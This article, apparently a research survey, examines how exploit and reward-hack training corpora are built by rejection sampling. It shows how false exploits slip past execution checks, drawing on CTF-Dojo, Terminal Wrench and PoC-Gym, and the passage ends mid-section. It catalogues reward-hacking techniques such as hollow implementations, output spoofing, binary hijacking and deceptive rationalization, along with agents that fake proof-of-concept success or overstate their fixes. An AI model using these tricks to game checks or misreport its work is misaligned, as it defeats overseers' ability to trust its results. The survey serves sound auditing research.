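# Rejection-sampled exploit corpora: how false exploits enter the training data and how to audit for them

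## How execution checks are used to build exploit datasets

An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that uses a flaw to get an effect the system's designer meant to forbid, such as reading another user's file. An exploit corpus is a dataset of examples labelled "successful exploit". Researchers use these corpora mostly to train language models, some for security work and some for spotting misbehaviour in other models. Experts write exploits far too slowly to supply enough training data, so models generate much of the recent data. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and the attempts that pass go into the dataset.

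### Vulnerabilities, flags and verifiers

An exploit takes advantage of a flaw called a vulnerability. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the usual definition: a weakness in software or hardware logic that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program assigns each vulnerability in its catalogue a unique identifier, the CVE ID, so that vendors and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A proof of concept (PoC) is a small program meant to trigger a particular vulnerability and so show that it is real.

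A CVE entry makes a poor training task by itself because it usually holds only a short description and some links, with no working copy of the vulnerable software. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) cites expert estimates of 5 to 24 hours to rebuild one. Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions avoid most of this work. The organisers build a deliberately vulnerable program, website or file and plant a secret string, the flag, in it. Contestants score by submitting that string, so a dataset builder can check an attempt by comparing two strings, which takes no expertise and almost no time.

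That comparison is a simple case of a verifier, an automatic check that runs an attempt to determine whether it counts as a success. For a PoC, the verifier usually runs the vulnerable software under a sanitizer, extra code that reports illegal memory operations, and checks for a report. In most recent corpora, the unit of data is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and outputs on one attempt.

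Exploit corpora collect either attacks on vulnerable software or reward hacks, which exploit the verifier by satisfying it without doing the intended task, for example by replacing a test with one that always passes. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged the relevant parts of eleven public reward-hack datasets into 92,761 rows, but 66,760 of those are multiple-choice questions that contain no attack. Its agent trajectories come from a handful of sources, including Terminal Wrench and TRACE. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE to test detectors on 54 subcategories of hack in coding tasks. *HackTrace* (2026) is larger, with 173,561 labelled trajectories on programming-contest problems. Its prompts deliberately elicit shortcuts, and each problem has both visible and hidden tests.

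If an agent finds a stray copy of the flag and submits it without attacking anything, the label "successful exploit" is wrong in a corpus of software attacks but right in a corpus of reward hacks. The error to worry about in a reward-hack corpus is an honest solution labelled as a hack. Honest solutions and hacks both pass the visible check, so a reward-hack corpus needs a second source of labels. Quan and colleagues record whether each row's label came from human review, a language-model judge or a fixed rule. Corpora of software attacks have mostly relied on the verifier alone.

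### The rejection-sampling procedure

The standard way to build a dataset with a verifier is rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping only those the verifier accepts. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, traces the name to computational statistics, where it means sampling from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and discarding draws that fail a test. In ordinary language-model training, the test is usually a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Builders of exploit corpora use an execution check instead.

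1. A teacher model makes *k* separate attempts at each task, with enough randomness in its output that the attempts differ.
2. The verifier runs on every attempt.
3. The builders keep the trajectories that passed and drop the rest.
4. They remove duplicates.
5. They cap the number of trajectories from any one task, so that easy tasks do not swamp the dataset.
6. They fine-tune a student model on what remains, training it to predict the text of the kept trajectories piece by piece.

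The procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when it includes the last step. The student may be the same model as the teacher or a different one.

Sampling each task many times brings more hard tasks into the dataset, because a single attempt at a hard task rarely passes. If one attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A task that the teacher passes one time in twenty has a 5% chance of entering the dataset after one attempt and a 46% chance after twelve.

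It helps to write down what the student is learning from. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the teacher produces trajectory *y* on task *x*, and let *V*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Before deduplication and capping, the kept trajectories follow the distribution

*p*(*y* | *x*, pass) = π(*y* | *x*) · *V*(*x*, *y*) / *P*(pass | *x*).

This is the teacher's own behaviour, restricted to the attempts that passed. Nothing in the expression refers to an attack, so the builders have to encode their definition of "exploit" in *V*.

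### CTF-Dojo

The clearest public example is CTF-Dojo, which Zhuo, Wang and colleagues released in August 2025 with the paper *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They started from an archive of past competition challenges that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Removing overlaps with their test benchmarks left 658 tasks from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. A language model wrote the configuration files that package each task as a container, an isolated software environment that anyone can rebuild. In three independent runs of this pipeline, 650 of the 658 containers built every time and answered on the network as expected. The team also tested a tenth of the tasks by hand.

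CTF-Dojo's tasks use either fixed flags or flags that the container generates each time it starts, so that every attempt has its own. Fixed flags are stored in scrambled form, and a small program checks submissions against them. They are only correct if whoever originally solved the challenge recorded the answer correctly, and CTF-Dojo reports four wrongly recorded flags in the archive. A wrong stored flag makes the verifier reject a correct solution, which loses valid data but doesn't add false exploits to the corpus.

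Two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, each made six attempts per task, with hints from published solutions on some of them. Each attempt could run for up to 40 turns. Between attempts the pipeline changed port numbers, file paths and other incidental details, and this alone raised the number of tasks that Qwen3-Coder solved within four attempts from 169 to 211.

Twelve attempts at each of 658 tasks gave about 7,900 attempts. Of these, 1,006 captured the flag, roughly one in eight, and they covered 274 tasks. Deduplication, a cap of two trajectories per task and a length limit of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models process) then reduced the successful attempts to 486. Given the cap, at least 212 of the 274 tasks must have two trajectories each in the final set.

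The filter changed the make-up of the data a good deal, as a count of solved tasks by category shows.

| Category | Tasks | Solved at least once | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 | 62% |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 | 12% |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 | 42% |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 | 42% |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Web | 21 | 8 | 38% |

Binary exploitation, or attacking a compiled program through flaws such as memory errors, is probably what most people think of as an "exploit". It makes up a quarter of the tasks but only 7% of the solved ones. More than half of the solved tasks are cryptography puzzles.

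Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on the 486 trajectories and tested them on 323 tasks from three other CTF benchmarks. They measured Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, estimated from three attempts per task. Pass@1 rose from 22.0% to 31.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 20.1% to 25.7% for the 14-billion model, and from 13.3% to 18.9% for the 8-billion model. The 32-billion model scored higher than both of its teacher models, which scored 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tasks. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of trajectories, with no sign of levelling off at 486.

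These results are from 2025, and the field has moved on since. By August 2026, *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) could cite thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in operating systems and browsers. Training data has also moved from contest puzzles towards real software. Luo and colleagues used multiple agents to turn CVE entries into more than 1,000 runnable environments, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 trajectories from them. Its score on their benchmark of recent CVEs rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. CyberForge's pipeline plants new vulnerabilities in existing C and C++ projects instead of relying on disclosed ones, and has produced 1,034 across 80 projects. Fine-tuning on the resulting trajectories raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score on a patching test from 58.0% to 72.7%. Both projects measure repair rather than attack,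 so CTF-Dojo is still the better guide to how a corpus of attack trajectories is built. Some groups train without a stored corpus, and *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on generated cryptography challenges as a separate route.

### Corpora built without execution

Before CTF-Dojo, the same team produced training data in this form without executing any commands. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,188 writeups, the explanations that contestants publish after a competition. A language model played both the contestant, which was given only the task description, and the terminal, which had the writeup and the flag in its prompt and invented the output of each command. The team generated three trajectories per writeup and kept those that ended with the right flag, followed the expected format and, according to a further model check, matched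 the writeup. After the same length limit as in CTF-Dojo, 9,464 trajectories remained.

That is about half of everything they generated, compared with one in eight attempts for CTF-Dojo before its cap and length limit. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but a simulated terminal with the flag in its prompt from the start probably accepts some attempts that would fail on a real machine. A flag match is therefore much weaker evidence that an exploit worked. The authors also point to the risk of invented behaviour and unrealistic output.

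Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Cyber-Zero's data reached 33.4% on the same three benchmarks, slightly above CTF-Dojo's 31.9%. The gap is about five tasks out of 323, and the two papers sampled their test attempts differently, so the ranking means little. CTF-Dojo did need only about a twentieth of the data. But Cyber-Zero's thousands of trajectories with imaginary outputs produced a similar gain, which suggests that a benchmark gain is weak evidence about whether the examples in a corpus are real attacks.

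Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, also built their dataset without running any exploits. They took published exploits for about 4,500 real vulnerabilities (CVEs), filtered them with pattern matching, and had a strong language model rewrite them into complete, consistently formatted scripts. Because they didn't observe how the exploits behaved, they couldn't use rejection sampling to remove those that failed. The evaluation didn't run exploits either. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, compared each exploit that a trained model wrote with a reference version and gave it up to 26 points on eight criteria, including "reproducibility". Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 6.58 to 9.38 on remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. On path traversal, where an attacker reads files outside the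 permitted folder, the score fell from 13.53 to 10.18. It is hard to know whether either change affected how many exploits work. Chen and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend that future evaluations keep execution as the main test of correctness and use judges for secondary qualities such as completeness.

### What a pass establishes

Execution checks catch failures that are easy to miss by reading. A rewritten exploit can look complete to a human or a model and still fail on its first line. The checks also rule out claims that have no observable effect, which models often make. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 42.3% of their benchmark's vulnerabilities under one agent framework and 27.8% under another. They attribute the gap to instructions, because the second framework never told the model to run the tests, so the model overestimated its fixes and stopped too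 early. A corpus that accepted such a model's own reports of success would include many failures. Lbath and colleagues discard any trajectory in which the model claims success but fails their check, just as they discard one in which it admits failure.

A well-designed check can also be demanding. CyberForge accepts a planted vulnerability only if the altered project still passes all its own tests and the PoC triggers on the altered version but not on the original. This rules out inputs that would crash any version of the program. A flag that is a long random string is unlikely to be guessed, so an agent that submits the right one almost certainly got it from somewhere.

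A pass establishes that the verifier's condition held on that run, but not why it held. Each kind of check leaves something different unknown.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flag comparison on a real target | The submitted string equals the stored one | Whether the agent got the string through the intended attack |
| Flag comparison in a simulated terminal | The generated text contains the flag | Whether any of the commands would work on a real machine |
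| Sanitizer report on the vulnerable version | The program made a detectable error on this input | Whether the named vulnerability caused the error |
| Comparison of vulnerable and clean versions | The effect appeared on one version only | Whether the intended flaw, or some other difference between the two runs, produced it |

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, list ways an agent can get a flag without working out the exploit: an exposed copy of the flag, a solution remembered from training data, a writeup found online or a lucky guess. They single out CTF-Dojo because it trains on trajectories that its builders verified only by the flag, without examining how the agent got it. That description is largely fair, although Zhuo and colleagues did read a fifth of their trajectories. They were looking for leftover text from the hints, so an agent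 that had stumbled on an exposed flag would have passed that inspection.

The label on each example therefore implies more than the verifier measured. Let *E* be 1 when a trajectory carried out the attack that its label names, and 0 otherwise. The builders want trajectories with *E* = 1 but select those with *V* = 1. An accepted trajectory with *E* = 0 is a spurious exploit, and the corpus's contamination rate is the share of accepted trajectories that are spurious, *P*(*E* = 0 | *V* = 1). CTF-Dojo's published counts show 1,006 trajectories with *V* = 1 before trimming and 486 after, but not how many of them have *E* = 1.

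## Why selecting on success concentrates false examples

Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can produce a corpus with a large share of false examples. Filtering removes the failed attempts, which are usually the great majority, so spurious passes that were a negligible fraction of all attempts can become a large fraction of what remains. That fraction depends mostly on how often the teacher model carries out the real attack.

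### The contamination formula

For a single attempt at a task, let *g* be the probability that the attempt is genuine and passes (*E* = 1 and *V* = 1), and let *h* be the probability that it is spurious and passes (*E* = 0 and *V* = 1). The verifier accepts the attempt with probability *g* + *h*. By the definition of conditional probability, the contamination rate is

*P*(*E* = 0 | *V* = 1) = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

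Suppose that *h* is 1% and the teacher makes 10,000 attempts.

| Chance of a genuine pass (*g*) | Genuine passes | Spurious passes | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

The verifier makes the same hundred mistakes in every row. Only the number of genuine passes that dilute them changes.

The contamination rate is the share of accepted attempts that are false. It differs from the verifier's false-positive rate, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors in reinforcement learning, defines as the probability that a verifier rewards an incorrect response. In the last row, the verifier accepts only about 1% of incorrect attempts, yet two thirds of the corpus is false. The synthesis also counts a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the reward is supposed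 to reflect valid reasoning. A correct flag obtained without the attack is a false positive in the same sense.

Builders see only the pass rate, *g* + *h*. Contamination is *h* divided by the pass rate, so a low pass rate is a warning sign. Pass rates vary a lot within a single corpus. *Polar* (2026) describes a corpus of software repairs filtered on one pass/fail bit. The filter accepted 504 of 1,638 attempts, and acceptance ranged from over 50% in one code repository to below 20% in others. If 1% of attempts passed spuriously in every repository, contamination would be under 2% where acceptance was over 50%, and over 5% where it was below 20%.

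The spread is wider in CTF-Dojo, whose teachers solved 62% of the cryptography tasks and 12% of the binary exploitation tasks within twelve attempts per task. If all tasks within a category were equally hard, this would imply pass rates of about 7.7% and 1.1% per attempt. One spurious pass per thousand attempts would then make about 1% of the accepted cryptography trajectories false, and 9% of the binary exploitation ones. Tasks do vary in difficulty, so the true average pass rates are higher and these contamination figures are too high. They are still a rough guide to the ordering, and binary exploitation, the category that most resembles real attacks on software, is probably the worst affected.

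Holding *h* fixed also makes hard tasks look better than they are. A model that rarely solves a task produces more wrong attempts, and each is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled at least 50 solutions per task from each model, kept those that passed the standard tests, and ran them against a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of passes that were false rose almost linearly as the model's accuracy fell. A cheaper, weaker teacher therefore gives the builders fewer genuine passes and more false ones. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to limit how useful rejection sampling is for producing training data, although they didn't train any models to check.

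### More attempts and per-task caps

If errors are independent and each attempt has probability *h* of passing spuriously, the chance of at least one spurious pass in *k* attempts at a task is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*. With *h* at 1%, this is about 6% for six attempts and 63% for a hundred. A builder who samples heavily should therefore expect most tasks to yield at least one false example.

More attempts per task raise the contamination rate if the builders stop at the first pass. Otherwise the rate stays the same, because genuine passes accumulate at the same pace as false ones. The appendix to the study of Python tasks models this with values estimated from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the incorrect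 ones. Of the solutions that pass on the first attempt, 16% are false, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. The share rises, even though the verifier's error rate is constant, because most of the easy tasks have already passed and left the pool.

A per-task cap has a similar effect. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the cap that Zhuo and colleagues later used for CTF-Dojo, to stop easy tasks from dominating the data. Training with a cap of two trajectories per task was faster and gave slightly better performance than training on the full dataset.

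However, the surplus easy trajectories were mostly genuine. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks with *g* = 50% and 100 hard tasks with *g* = 0.5%, with *h* = 1% for both and six attempts per task. If the cap keeps passing trajectories at random, the expected numbers are:

| | Easy tasks: genuine | Easy tasks: spurious | Hard tasks: genuine | Hard tasks: spurious | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
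| No cap | 300 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.8% |
| Cap of two | 185 | 3.7 | 3 | 6 | 4.9% |

The cap discards well over a third of the easy trajectories and almost none of the hard ones, because a hard task rarely passes more than twice in six attempts. The difference grows with more attempts per task. The capped corpus is 7.3% false at twelve attempts per task and 27% false at a hundred. Without a cap, the figure stays at 3.8%.

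The share of false examples also depends on how the builders choose which two trajectories to keep. The SWE-Gym paper ranks successful trajectories by the number of rounds the model took and prefers the shorter ones. An agent that happens to find a stray copy of a flag probably finishes sooner than one that works out the attack. If spurious trajectories were always the shortest, the share in the six-attempt example would be 6.1%. Choosing at random avoids this bias and has no drawback.

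### Random errors and fixed loopholes

These calculations assume that spurious passes are independent. Some are, for example when a check depends on timing and occasionally gives the wrong result. A wrong attempt that passed such a check once would probably fail if rerun, and the false examples would be spread thinly across tasks.

A fixed loophole is a flaw in a task that lets the same wrong behaviour pass every time. Suppose that two of the 100 hard tasks have a loophole that every attempt finds, and that the verifier makes no other errors. Six attempts per task again give 12 spurious trajectories and a contamination rate of 3.8%. But all 12 come from two tasks, and they are probably near-copies with enough differences in wording to survive a search for exact duplicates. The proportion of tasks with any spurious pass is 1%, compared with 6% if the errors were independent.

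The cap now leaves four of the 12 false trajectories, and contamination falls to 2.1%. So whether a cap makes a corpus cleaner or dirtier depends on the kind of error the verifier makes, which the builders usually don't know when they choose the cap.

Much of the error seems to be tied to particular tasks. In the Python experiments, a subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the gap between weak and strong models. Attempts at the same task also tend to resemble each other. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems repeatedly and found that on some of them the model failed often, but with nearly the same wrong answer each time, so a check that accepts such an answer once will accept it again.

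Clusters can also extend across tasks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that similar exploits recur in tasks that share testing infrastructure, and that many individual tasks have several separate loopholes. A per-task cap doesn't limit repetition across tasks, and closing one loophole in a task can leave others open. Still, repairing a task lowers *h* for every later attempt at it. In response to community review, the maintainers of Terminal Bench revised 28 of its 89 command-line tasks for version 2.1. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses the revised version as its base because that version contains fewer unknown loopholes.

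### Repeated rounds of sampling and training

Builders often repeat the whole procedure, with the fine-tuned student as the next round's teacher.

Suppose one task has a spurious behaviour that always passes, and the student reproduces the accepted trajectories in exactly the same proportions. Its chance of a genuine pass goes from *g* to *g* / (*g* + *h*), and its chance of a spurious pass goes from *h* to *h* / (*g* + *h*). Both are divided by *g* + *h*, so their ratio and the contamination rate don't change. The same holds if the student moves only a fraction *α* of the way towards the accepted data, because this multiplies both *g* and *h* by 1 − *α* + *α* / (*g* + *h*).

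On a hard task with *g* = 0.5% and *h* = 1%, one perfect round raises *g* to 33% and *h* to 67%. The pass rate rises from 1.5% to 100%, but two thirds of the passes are still false.

Contamination rises across the corpus, even though it does not rise within any individual task, because hard tasks now pass as often as easy ones and so supply half of the accepted trajectories. If the spurious passes in the 200-task example were all repeatable, one perfect round would raise overall contamination from 3.8% to 34%.

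The ratio stays fixed only under some fairly strong assumptions:

- The verifier accepts the same spurious behaviours in every round.
- The student learns genuine and spurious behaviour equally readily. A shortcut that works on many tasks might spread faster than an attack specific to one, while real skill that carries over to new tasks would push the other way.
- The builders keep every pass, without caps or a preference for short trajectories.
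- They sample enough that both kinds of pass appear in their true proportions. Six attempts at a hard task usually yield no pass at all, and if they yield one that happens to be spurious, the student sees only a false example for that task.

If the hard task's spurious passes were instead random, the student would learn to make the wrong attempts, but the verifier would still accept only about 1% of them. After one perfect round, two thirds of the student's attempts would be wrong, and contamination on the task would drop from 67% to 2%. In general, each perfect round multiplies *h*/*g* by the verifier's false-positive rate divided by its true-positive rate (the share of genuine attempts it accepts).

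Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a related result in *Rate or Fate?* for reinforcement learning, where the model also learns from its failures. In their theoretical model, the share of incorrect attempts shrinks towards zero whenever the verifier accepts correct attempts more often than incorrect ones. As long as that condition holds, noise only slows the decline. When they added artificial noise to the rewards in a Python coding task, learning reversed at about the noise level they had predicted.

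I think this offers little reassurance about exploit corpora, because the noise in that model affects all incorrect attempts equally. The training algorithm cannot distinguish a loophole that always passes from a correct solution. Rad and colleagues also show that, among correct solutions, the initially most common one eventually displaces the others. Applied to loopholes, this implies that a shortcut that starts out twice as common as the real attack would take over entirely. Measurements so far are milder, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a false-positive share that stayed flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning.

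In theory, the verifier also determines the eventual result of repeated filtering and retraining. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that filtered retraining can improve a model at first but eventually pulls it towards the verifier's estimate, including any bias in that estimate. They also summarise earlier work in which retraining on curated data converges to the set of outputs with the highest reward. With a pass/fail check, that set contains every output that passes, including false exploits.

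Real rounds change a model much less than perfect ones would. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports that two rounds with 30 attempts per task raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on separate test tasks from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0%. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% and went no higher. These scores don't separate *g* from *h*, but they suggest that one or two rounds move a model only a small part of the way towards its training data, at least on tasks it hasn't seen.

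### How Terminal Wrench was built

Testing any of this requires a corpus that includes both kinds of passing run and labels them separately. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), released in April, is one such corpus. Because it collects reward hacks, the spurious examples are honest solutions.

The team started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line on tasks such as writing scripts, configuring services and training models. They collected the data in two stages.

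1. They appended an instruction to each task telling the agent to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. Several models and versions of the instruction produced over 40,000 attempts. A language-model judge classified every attempt as a serious exploit, a minor hack, a legitimate solution or a failure.
2. They took the 395 tasks with at least one hack and ran further attempts on them in a more thorough search. After automated classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed 331 tasks as hackable.

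The hackable share ranged from 13% to 24% across the five benchmarks. One of them, SETA, supplied 241 of the tasks. In later work, a team with some of the same members reported 323 hackable environments.

All the published attempts come from the second stage. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made 6,289 of them: 3,632 hacks, 1,216 honest solutions and 1,441 that earned no reward. The release also includes 2,352 successful runs in which the same models were not told to cheat. These runs serve as honest comparison cases for testing detectors.

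Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into eleven categories. A hack can belong to more than one, and the average is about 1.8.

| Category | Hacks | Why the pass was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | The tests passed, but the program had no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | The expected output was present, but nothing had computed it |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | The result met the wording of the task and defeated its purpose |
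| Structural extraction | 529 | The answers came from the verifier's code or an answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | The agent had altered the system tools or libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | A trivial method happened to satisfy the tests |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | The agent had changed shared data that affected the result |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | A text search found the required terms in code that did nothing |
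| Metric spoofing | 236 | The agent had manipulated a timer, counter or score |
| Security downgrading | 80 | The agent reported compliance after weakening security |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | The agent presented the exploit as legitimate behaviour |

Hollow implementations appear in 62% of the hacks and the more elaborate attacks on system tools in 12%, so most of the cheating a model would learn from this corpus is fairly simple.

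### Honest solutions labelled as hacks

If the team had used simple rejection sampling, telling the agent to cheat and keeping every rewarded run as a hack, 1,216 of the 4,848 labels (25%) would have been wrong. This contamination rate varies widely between models.

| Model | Attempts | Hacks | Honest solutions | No reward | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 48% |
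| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 2.5% |
| All three | 6,289 | 3,632 | 1,216 | 1,441 | 25% |

These counts can't refute the formula, which is an identity, but they do test the assumption that *h* is small and roughly constant. That assumption fails badly here. The chance that an attempt produced a hack, *g*, was 45% for Claude Opus 4.6, 61% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chance of a rewarded honest solution, *h*, was 42%, 9% and 1.8% respectively. Nearly all of the variation in contamination comes from *h*.

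Differences between the tasks don't explain this, since each model was given between 313 and 323 of them. Ability doesn't explain it either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro contributed 984 of the honest comparison runs, more than either of the other models, so it could evidently solve many of these tasks when it wasn't told to cheat.

The most likely explanation is that the models responded differently to the instruction. In attempts that didn't produce a hack, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly about three times in four, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with no reward 94% of the time, as we would expect if it kept trying to cheat and failed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), which reused the data, describes the honest solutions as refusals to hack. That may be too strong, because Zhong and colleagues say only that an agent may ignore the instruction, and some agents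 might have looked for a shortcut, found none and done the work instead. The motive doesn't matter for labelling, because either way the instruction to cheat is a poor guide to whether the agent cheated.

The 25% figure depends on the judge. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 environments with a judged hack by hand and found no false positives, which is good evidence that the runs labelled as hacks are hacks. This check doesn't measure how many of the 1,216 "honest" runs were hacks that the judge missed. Any such runs would mean the true contamination rate is lower.

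Task selection, by contrast, reduces the share of false examples. The 331 tasks are in the corpus because someone hacked them. The judge found no hacks in the 1,465 tasks that the first stage ruled out, so every rewarded run there counted as an honest solution. A builder who kept rewarded runs from all 1,860 tasks would have built a corpus much more contaminated with honest solutions.

A later experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this effect. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 77 Terminal Bench tasks, only 28 of which their earlier audit had found hackable. A judge marked 10.0% of the passing attacks as legitimate solutions. When the model attacked the original verifiers without a hint about a known exploit, the share was about a fifth, compared with 2.5% for the same model in Terminal Wrench. Differences in prompts and judges may account for some of the gap, but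 the formula predicts such a gap when hacks are harder to find and honest solutions are not.

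## How a false exploit passes an execution check

The false examples in a corpus of software attacks are spurious exploits, unlike those in Terminal Wrench. Sometimes no attack happened, and the program produced the sign of success by itself. Sometimes the effect on the target was real but came from something other than the named vulnerability. In other cases, the agent looked up the answer. Researchers' counts of each kind suggest that the 1% chance of a spurious pass used in the examples above is often too low.

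### Programs that report their own success

An execution check is weakest when the program under test reports its own result. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by having coding agents write PoCs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, then checking which of the accepted PoCs had actually run the vulnerable code.

The agent receives the project's source code, a goal and a way to check that the goal was met. For example, the goal might be to make the project create a certain file, and the check would be whether the file exists. A language model writes the goal and the check from the public description of the vulnerability. In some runs the agent also receives a trace, which is a path through the code from a point where outside input enters to a security-sensitive operation (the sink). A static analysis tool, which examines code without running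 it, proposes the traces, and a language model selects up to five per project. The agent writes a single Java program, and the pipeline runs it against the vulnerable version of the project. If the program fails, the agent gets a summary of what went wrong and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

Gezgin and colleagues define two levels of validity:

- A program is *runtime-valid* if it exits without an error, prints a fixed success marker and, in runs with a trace, executes the trace's sink.
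- A program is *post-hoc valid* if it is runtime-valid and also executes the code that the benchmark's curators had identified as vulnerable, using the official patch as a guide.

The success marker is the weak point because the generated program prints it. The agent is prompted to print the marker only after a check confirms the effect, but it also writes that check.

| Setting | Runs | Runtime-valid | Reached the vulnerable code | Accepted programs that did not reach it |
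|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 60 | 52 | 22 | 58% |
| With a trace | 278 | 64 | 43 | 33% |
| All | 338 | 116 | 65 | 44% |

The 65 programs cover 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. If a builder had kept every runtime-valid program, at least 44% of the examples in the corpus would never have touched the code they were meant to attack.

When the check also required the program to reach the sink, the chance of a spurious pass fell from 50% per run to about 8%. The chance of a genuine pass also fell, from 37% to 15%, probably because many of the selected traces lead to the wrong part of the project. Gezgin and colleagues warn against attributing these changes to the extra condition alone, since the agent's prompt also changed.

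Without traces, the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, had the highest pass rate, with runtime-valid programs for 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities, compared with 17 each for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. But only 5 of its 18 programs reached the vulnerable code, compared with 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9 for GPT-5. A low pass rate is a warning sign when *h* is roughly constant, but here *h* varied so much that the model with the highest pass rate also had the highest contamination. The retry loop may have contributed, because it reports which condition failed and stops at the first pass. An agent that can't exploit the flaw therefore gets several more chances to find something else that the verifier accepts.

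Gezgin and colleagues read through the programs that were runtime-valid but not post-hoc valid, and found five recurring kinds of failure.

| Failure type | How the program satisfied the check | Why the pass was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded result | It supplied its own component, which returned the expected result | The project's code had no part in producing the result |
| Simulated vulnerability | It contained its own version of the flawed logic and attacked that | The project's real code never ran |
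| Unreliable validation | It printed a success message even if its own test had failed | The message didn't depend on the outcome |
| Benign use | It produced the expected file through a normal, permitted call | Any user of the library could do the same |
| Brute-force probing | It called many methods with promising names and varied inputs | Nothing tied the result to the named vulnerability |

Simulated vulnerabilities are probably the hardest of these to spot by reading. One of the 20 vulnerabilities is in plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archive files. An agent wrote its own unpacking method with the careless handling of file paths described in the public report, then exploited that method. Because the flaw matches the description and the attack works, a reviewer could easily miss that the program never calls the library.

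Some failures began before the agent wrote anything. For the same plexus-archiver vulnerability, the prompt described the general class of flaw but left out the details specific to the project, so the agent had little else to work from. For another vulnerability, in archive unpacking, the selected trace mostly followed a different kind of file handling. A bad trace is especially harmful because an exploit must reach the trace's sink to be accepted, so the agent has to target the wrong place to pass.

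Even a relevant trace can end at a line that doesn't show whether the attack worked. In the paper's worked example, a database-injection flaw in JeecgBoot, the trace ends at a line in the project's own input filter that writes an injection warning to the error log. That line presumably runs when the filter catches suspicious input, so an agent could meet the sink condition by having its attack blocked. Accepted programs ran, on average, only about half of the steps on their trace (43% to 58%, depending on the model). Many probably called code near the sink directly, bypassing the point where an attacker's input would enter.

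### Reaching the vulnerable code without triggering the flaw

Even the figure of 65 is likely too high. In a real exploit, execution reaches the flawed code, the input makes that code misbehave, and the misbehaviour causes the effect. The post-hoc check covers only the first step. It compares the lines the program executed with the line range of the vulnerable method, so running any line of the method is enough to pass.

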